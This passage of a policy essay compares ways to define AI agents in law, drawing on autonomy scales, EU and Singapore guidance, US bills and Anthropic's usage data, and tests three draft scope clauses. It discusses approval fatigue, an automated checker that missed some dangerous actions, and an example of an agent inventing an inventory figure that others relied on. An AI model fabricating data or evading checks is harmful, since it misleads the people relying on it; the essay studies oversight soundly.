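Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and counts as Level 5 if its score reaches a chosen threshold on all of them. If it falls short, a person or another AI gives approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent passes. An agent that needs more help gets a lower level.

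This works for a capable agent that stops for approval, because it can't finish until somebody answers. But an incompetent agent that never asks needs a lot of help to pass, so the evaluation gives it a low autonomy level even if its developer has released it to run alone. The level therefore depends partly on capability, and it is misleadingly low for an agent that a regulator should worry about.

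### Whether agent scales repeat the faults of driving levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the levels of driving automation in J3016. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, cites J3016 as proof that regulation can be based on such scales. ARC adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

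One objection is that driving levels have serious faults even for cars. The manufacturer sets the level, and the level doesn't show how dangerous the vehicle is. Driving is also a single task, whereas an agent may draft an email and then transfer money. The Defense Science Board rejected levels for military systems because a mission contains many functions, and an office agent's work does too. A.4, at which an agent works alone "in certain circumstances", is even harder to apply to agents, because an engineer can list the roads, speeds and weather that suit a car, but nobody has a comparable list for an agent that accepts any request.

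Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body set an agent's level by running its own tests and issuing an *autonomy certificate*. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that it behaves at a certain level and no higher. The certificate would cover one set of tools and one environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed. J3016 requires no comparable evidence or certificate.

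Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assess potential harm separately from autonomy, through efficacy, another of their four dimensions. They accept that an agent's profile can change when it gets new tools, memory or users, and they recommend reassessing each deployment regularly. Mitchell and colleagues' scale offers another way to avoid relying on declared intentions, because an inspector can check the code to see whether a model's output runs as a new program. Feng and colleagues think code inspection is a useful preliminary check but misses how agents and users interact.

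These answers address self-classification better than they address changes to an agent. A company may connect its agent to a new database every week, and each connection could invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues would allow faster renewal for minor updates, but an agent that writes its own tools might exceed its certified level during a task. The certificate also states an agent's maximum level, so OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which the index rates at Levels 2 to 4, would need a Level 4 certificate even for customers who never let it buy anything.

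Grading permissions instead of products would avoid some of this. Each function would get its own grade, as in the better weapon definitions, so an agent could be free to search and draft but need a person's approval to pay. Staufer and colleagues found four browser agents that already work this way, asking for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying.

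## Writing a scope clause for rules on AI agents

A legislator who wants to require AI agents to ask for approval at high-risk steps must first define which systems the requirement covers. Few official texts do this. Most apply an older definition to agents or describe agents loosely in voluntary guidance.

### The European Union uses its existing definitions

The AI Act doesn't define an agent. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents "are not a separate category of AI", but the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". The Commission may still consider a model's level of autonomy when deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk, a classification that brings extra duties.

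Since August 2, 2026, the Act has required providers of AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" to make sure people know when they are dealing with one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this requirement to agents "if they are capable of interacting" with the people who instruct them or with anyone else during a task, such as a hotel clerk who takes a booking. The agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. The Commission's list of covered systems includes coding agents but not code auto-completion.

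For agents, the Commission has largely replaced a test of intention with a test of capability. That makes sense for a product whose provider can't know what tasks it will get, but it goes somewhat beyond the word "intended". The guidelines don't apply until the Commission formally adopts them in all languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

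The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would also make it harder for a provider to avoid the high-risk class by declaring a modest purpose. A provider that presents its system as useful for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, would count as intending those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service wouldn't help if the provider's advertising promoted the excluded uses. But an ordinary office agent could become high-risk because its provider advertised it too vaguely.

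The European Commission also says in the draft that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", except as evidence that a system's task is narrow or preparatory. Linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose would count as one system. The duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

### Singapore separates permissions from freedom to decide

The most detailed official guidance on agents is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The framework acknowledges that there is "no consensus on what defines an AI agent" and describes agents as usually having "some degree of independent planning, decision-making, and action-taking" over several steps toward a user's goal. "Some degree" would be too vague for a criminal statute, but this matters less here because compliance is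 voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. Organizations are still legally accountable for what their agents do.

IMDA's distinction between *action-space* and *autonomy* can be more useful to a drafter. Action-space is the range of things an agent may do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how freely it decides what to do, which depends on its instructions and how much people are involved. An agent that can only read a database has a small action-space even if it runs unsupervised.

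IMDA grades human involvement in four steps, based on the user roles that Feng and colleagues proposed. It also recommends human approval before certain actions, whatever the agent's overall grade. The January version of the framework lists high-stakes decisions and irreversible actions, such as "permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments". The May version adds advice to monitor how often people overrule the agent and how long they take to respond, which could help identify reviewers who approve everything.

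### American bills of 2026

California's SB 1106 would define agentic AI in state law. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the case for the bill is that without such distinctions, legislators "could end up over-regulating or under-regulating" tools that differ widely in what they can do. The bill would also make the state's Office of Emergency Services consider agentic AI when it analyzes threats to critical infrastructure. Testing a definition in a threat analysis is fairly safe, because a mistake doesn't put anyone in breach of the law. But later bills may copy the wording and attach duties to it.

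FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026) records that the state Senate passed SB 1106 by 39–0 in May. The title suggests the senators may have been voting on a different subject, so the vote is poor evidence that they supported the definition.

Another California bill, SB 1159, would specify that a "person" entitled to take part in public meetings, records requests and similar procedures does not include AI systems, "autonomous agents, robots, or other nonhuman entities, whether physical or digital" (CalMatters summary). Nobody has to decide whether a program is an autonomous agent, because "other nonhuman entities" covers it anyway. That phrase arguably covers corporations too, which at least one of the affected laws counts as persons, but "physical or digital" suggests that the drafters meant machines.

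Illinois HB 3021 would have required businesses to tell consumers they were dealing with a "chatbot or AI agent" if the consumers might otherwise mistake it for a human representative. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the bill as failed. The definition of "AI agent" would hardly have mattered, because the duty depended on whether a reasonable consumer might be misled.

The word "agent" also has an older legal meaning, a person or company that acts for somebody else. According to congress.wiki, the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill on liability for AI products, has a section headed "Foreign agent registration requirement" in its part on foreign AI providers, where "agent" presumably refers to a provider's legal representative. A statute on AI agents would have to specify which kind of agent it covers.

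### How often users let an agent act alone

A user can often turn off an agent's requests for approval in seconds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best evidence of how people use this setting. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but they could see only individual tool calls from agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. They sampled 998,481 of these calls. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so Claude classified it.

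At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, which rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns (stretches of work) compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for problems.

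For other companies' agents, 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex ones. Overall, 73 percent of calls seemed to have a human in the loop, and 0.8 percent of actions seemed irreversible.

These figures have several weaknesses. They come from one company's customers, and nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering. Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. The researchers also couldn't tell real actions from tests. The rise in automatic approval comes from people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and any of them who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Some of the increase may reflect the kind of person who uses a coding agent that much.

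Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its main policy conclusion, that laws should not require people to approve every action. But the data strongly support its narrower claim that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system". Two people can use the same product, one approving every command and the other none.

The maker can change an agent's autonomy as well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. In auto mode, software checks the agent's actions in place of the user, and in August 2026 the company made this the default for individual and team subscribers. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that constant confirmations don't make people safe, but pointed out that auto mode had missed 11 percent of the dangerous actions in a test. A regulator's grade based on the product's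 default settings in July would have been out of date a month later, even if the model had stayed the same.

### Three draft clauses

The three clauses below are original drafts for comparing methods, and no legislature has proposed them. In all three, a system "chooses" an action if no person specified that particular action beforehand, and programs that work together on one task count as one system.

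- *By capability:* This law applies to any system that is capable of choosing and carrying out several actions toward a goal without a person approving each one.
- *By declared purpose:* This law applies to any system that, according to its provider, users may leave to choose and carry out actions unattended.
- *By critical functions:* This law applies whenever a system chooses an action and carries it out without a person approving that action, if the action could cause serious harm or could not readily be undone.

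Suppose the law's purpose is to give a person the chance to stop a serious mistake before the software makes it. The clauses can then be tested on six cases:

1. A chatbot searches the web several times to answer a question. It can't change anything outside the conversation, and its provider tells users to check its answers.
2. A fixed script copies a company's database to a backup server every night, using commands that a programmer wrote.
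3. A coding agent works on a live website and asks a programmer to approve each command.
4. The same agent works with approval switched off. Its provider offers this setting but warns that it is usually unsafe.
5. A team of agents handles refunds. One finds late orders, another picks the customers to compensate, and a third sends the money. The provider sells the team for unattended use.
6. An investment firm's trading algorithm buys and sells shares by a fixed formula, and the firm's documents say that nobody needs to approve single trades.

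Given its purpose, the law should cover cases 4 and 5. It does not need to cover case 3, where a person can already stop each command. A drafter might reasonably leave the trading algorithm to financial regulators, who already have rules for such programs, even though it could make a serious mistake.

| Case | Capability | Declared purpose | Critical functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with search | Yes | No | No |
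| Fixed script | No | No | No |
| Coding agent, each command approved | Yes | No | No |
| Coding agent, approval off | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Team of agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trading algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Clearly covered** | **5** | **2** | **3** |

The capability clause covers too many systems. It covers a chatbot that can't damage anything, because a web search is an action and the chatbot chooses its own search terms. It also covers the agent that needs approval for every command, because that agent is capable of working without approval.

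The declared-purpose clause gives the provider too much control. In case 4, the provider can say that unattended use goes against its advice, much as Tesla could say that its drivers had to watch the road. Anthropic's setting for skipping all approvals has "dangerously" in its name. A regulator could argue that a company that builds such a setting intends people to use it, and the Commission's approach to advertising would support that argument. But the outcome would still depend on the company's documents.

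The critical-functions clause comes closest to the purpose, but this is weak evidence in its favor because there are only six cases and the clause uses the same idea as the purpose. The clause also becomes too broad if one fact changes. Suppose the script deletes every customer account that nobody has used for a year. The programmer specifies the category and the script finds the accounts, so the script "chooses" in the same sense as a weapon with a target profile. The clause would therefore cover a ten-line program, and probably a lot of ordinary office software.

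A drafter could solve this by limiting the clause to AI systems in the European sense, which infer how to produce their outputs. That would exclude the script and the trading algorithm and leave only the two cases the law was meant for. But a trading program that had learned its formula from past prices would still be covered, so a drafter who wanted to leave trading to financial regulators would have to exclude trading by name.

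### Combining capability with critical functions

Another difficulty with the critical-functions clause is that the law covers the coding agent only while the programmer has approval turned off. A drone could similarly move in and out of paragraph 25 from one attack to the next.

As with the drone, the solution is to apply one test before use and another during it. Providers' duties, such as testing, would cover any system *capable of* performing the critical functions with the tools and settings the provider supplies. Users' duties, such as recording what the agent did, would apply only when the system performs those functions. The chatbot would fall outside the law because it has no tool that could do serious damage. The coding agent would need testing even if most customers approved every command. The clause needs to specify the provider's tools and settings because almost any chatbot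 could delete files if somebody connected it to a file system.

The word "person" also matters, because without it a provider could argue that auto mode's software approves each action, so the agent never acts without approval. An automatic check may well be safer than a tired programmer, and if so, a legislature could accept it as a way to comply. But using the check shouldn't take the agent out of scope, because then nobody would have a duty to find out how well the check works.

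A user might also approve actions in bulk, by telling the agent to "clean up whatever we don't need". The Geneva chair's reading of a "specific group of targets" helps classify such approvals. A programmer who approves deleting three named test databases has approved particular actions, but one who approves deleting "old databases" has approved only a category, and the agent still has to choose which databases belong to it.

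### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

The critical-functions clause copies the structure of the weapon definitions, but agents have no single act like firing. In an example from IMDA, an agent invents an inventory figure, and other agents rely on it when they order stock. The figure is easy to correct and each order may be small, so perhaps no single action meets the clause. Together, the orders could still leave the company with a warehouse full of parts it can't use.

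Adding "or series of actions" would cover this case, but the rule would then be hard to comply with, because a person can't approve a series that the agents haven't planned yet. Cumulative limits would be more practical. For instance, an agent might have to stop and ask for approval once its orders for the day exceeded a certain sum.

Agents' tasks are also open-ended. The Harpy has a library of radar signals, so its makers know what kind of thing it will attack. An agent that operates a computer can do anything a person could do with a browser, and nobody can list every serious action in advance. Seriousness would have to be judged during the task. If nobody is watching, the agent or its monitoring software would have to make that judgment, so the system would partly decide whether the law applied to it. A fixed list of actions, like the one in Singapore's January framework, would miss some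 serious actions but be much easier to check.

Unlike most weapons, agents also stop to ask questions. Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped itself more often than its users interrupted it. Human involvement therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model, and a definition based on permissions leaves that out. Giving a provider credit in a scope clause for training an agent to stop would be risky because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the agent may not stop at the right moments.

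Agents are easier to regulate than weapons in one respect, because people can undo most of what an agent does. If 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, a rule that required approval only for those would have a person approve about one action in 125, which is far less tiring than approving everything. But the burden would vary greatly between jobs. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so a sales agent that writes to customers all day would constantly have to stop for approval.

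### Regulating the harm or the sector instead

A legislature could avoid this drafting by making someone liable for the damage. The Rhode Island bill *H 8052* (2026) would make developers liable for certain injuries "regardless of the degree of care they exercised". Among other conditions, the AI system's conduct must be conduct that would count as negligence, or as an intentional tort or crime, "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind". Liability under the bill doesn't depend on how many steps the system took or who approved them.

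This approach has several advantages. A company can't escape liability by adding a nominal reviewer or describing its agent as an assistant. Courts can draw on their long experience of judging negligence instead of having to decide what counts as an agent, which nobody has much experience of doing. Legislators would not need to rewrite the law whenever a product's default settings changed.

Part of the difficulty is now deciding whom the law binds rather than what it regulates. The bill counts anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as a developer, so a three-person firm that adjusted a large company's model might be liable for an injury along with that company, or instead of it. Victims would also have to show that the system caused their injury, which is hard when several agents from different companies have worked on one task. Above all, liability comes after the harm. It gives developers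 a reason to be careful, but a weaker one for a small firm that couldn't pay the damages.

Regulating by sector can prevent harm. A financial regulator can set limits for trading programs, and a hospital regulator can decide which prescriptions need a doctor's signature, without either defining autonomy. The AI Act's high-risk list works in much the same way, but a sectoral approach can miss some harmful systems. The list's eight areas include employment, education and policing, but not software development in general. A coding agent that deleted a retailer's customer records would probably not be high-risk, so its provider would have few duties under the Act beyond disclosure.

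Liability and sectoral rules can therefore handle much of the regulation of AI agents, but some duties have to apply to agents in every sector before anything goes wrong. A liability law would give a maker a reason to add an off switch, which four products in the AI Agent Index apparently lack. But a legislature that wants to require one before the first accident has to say which systems need it.
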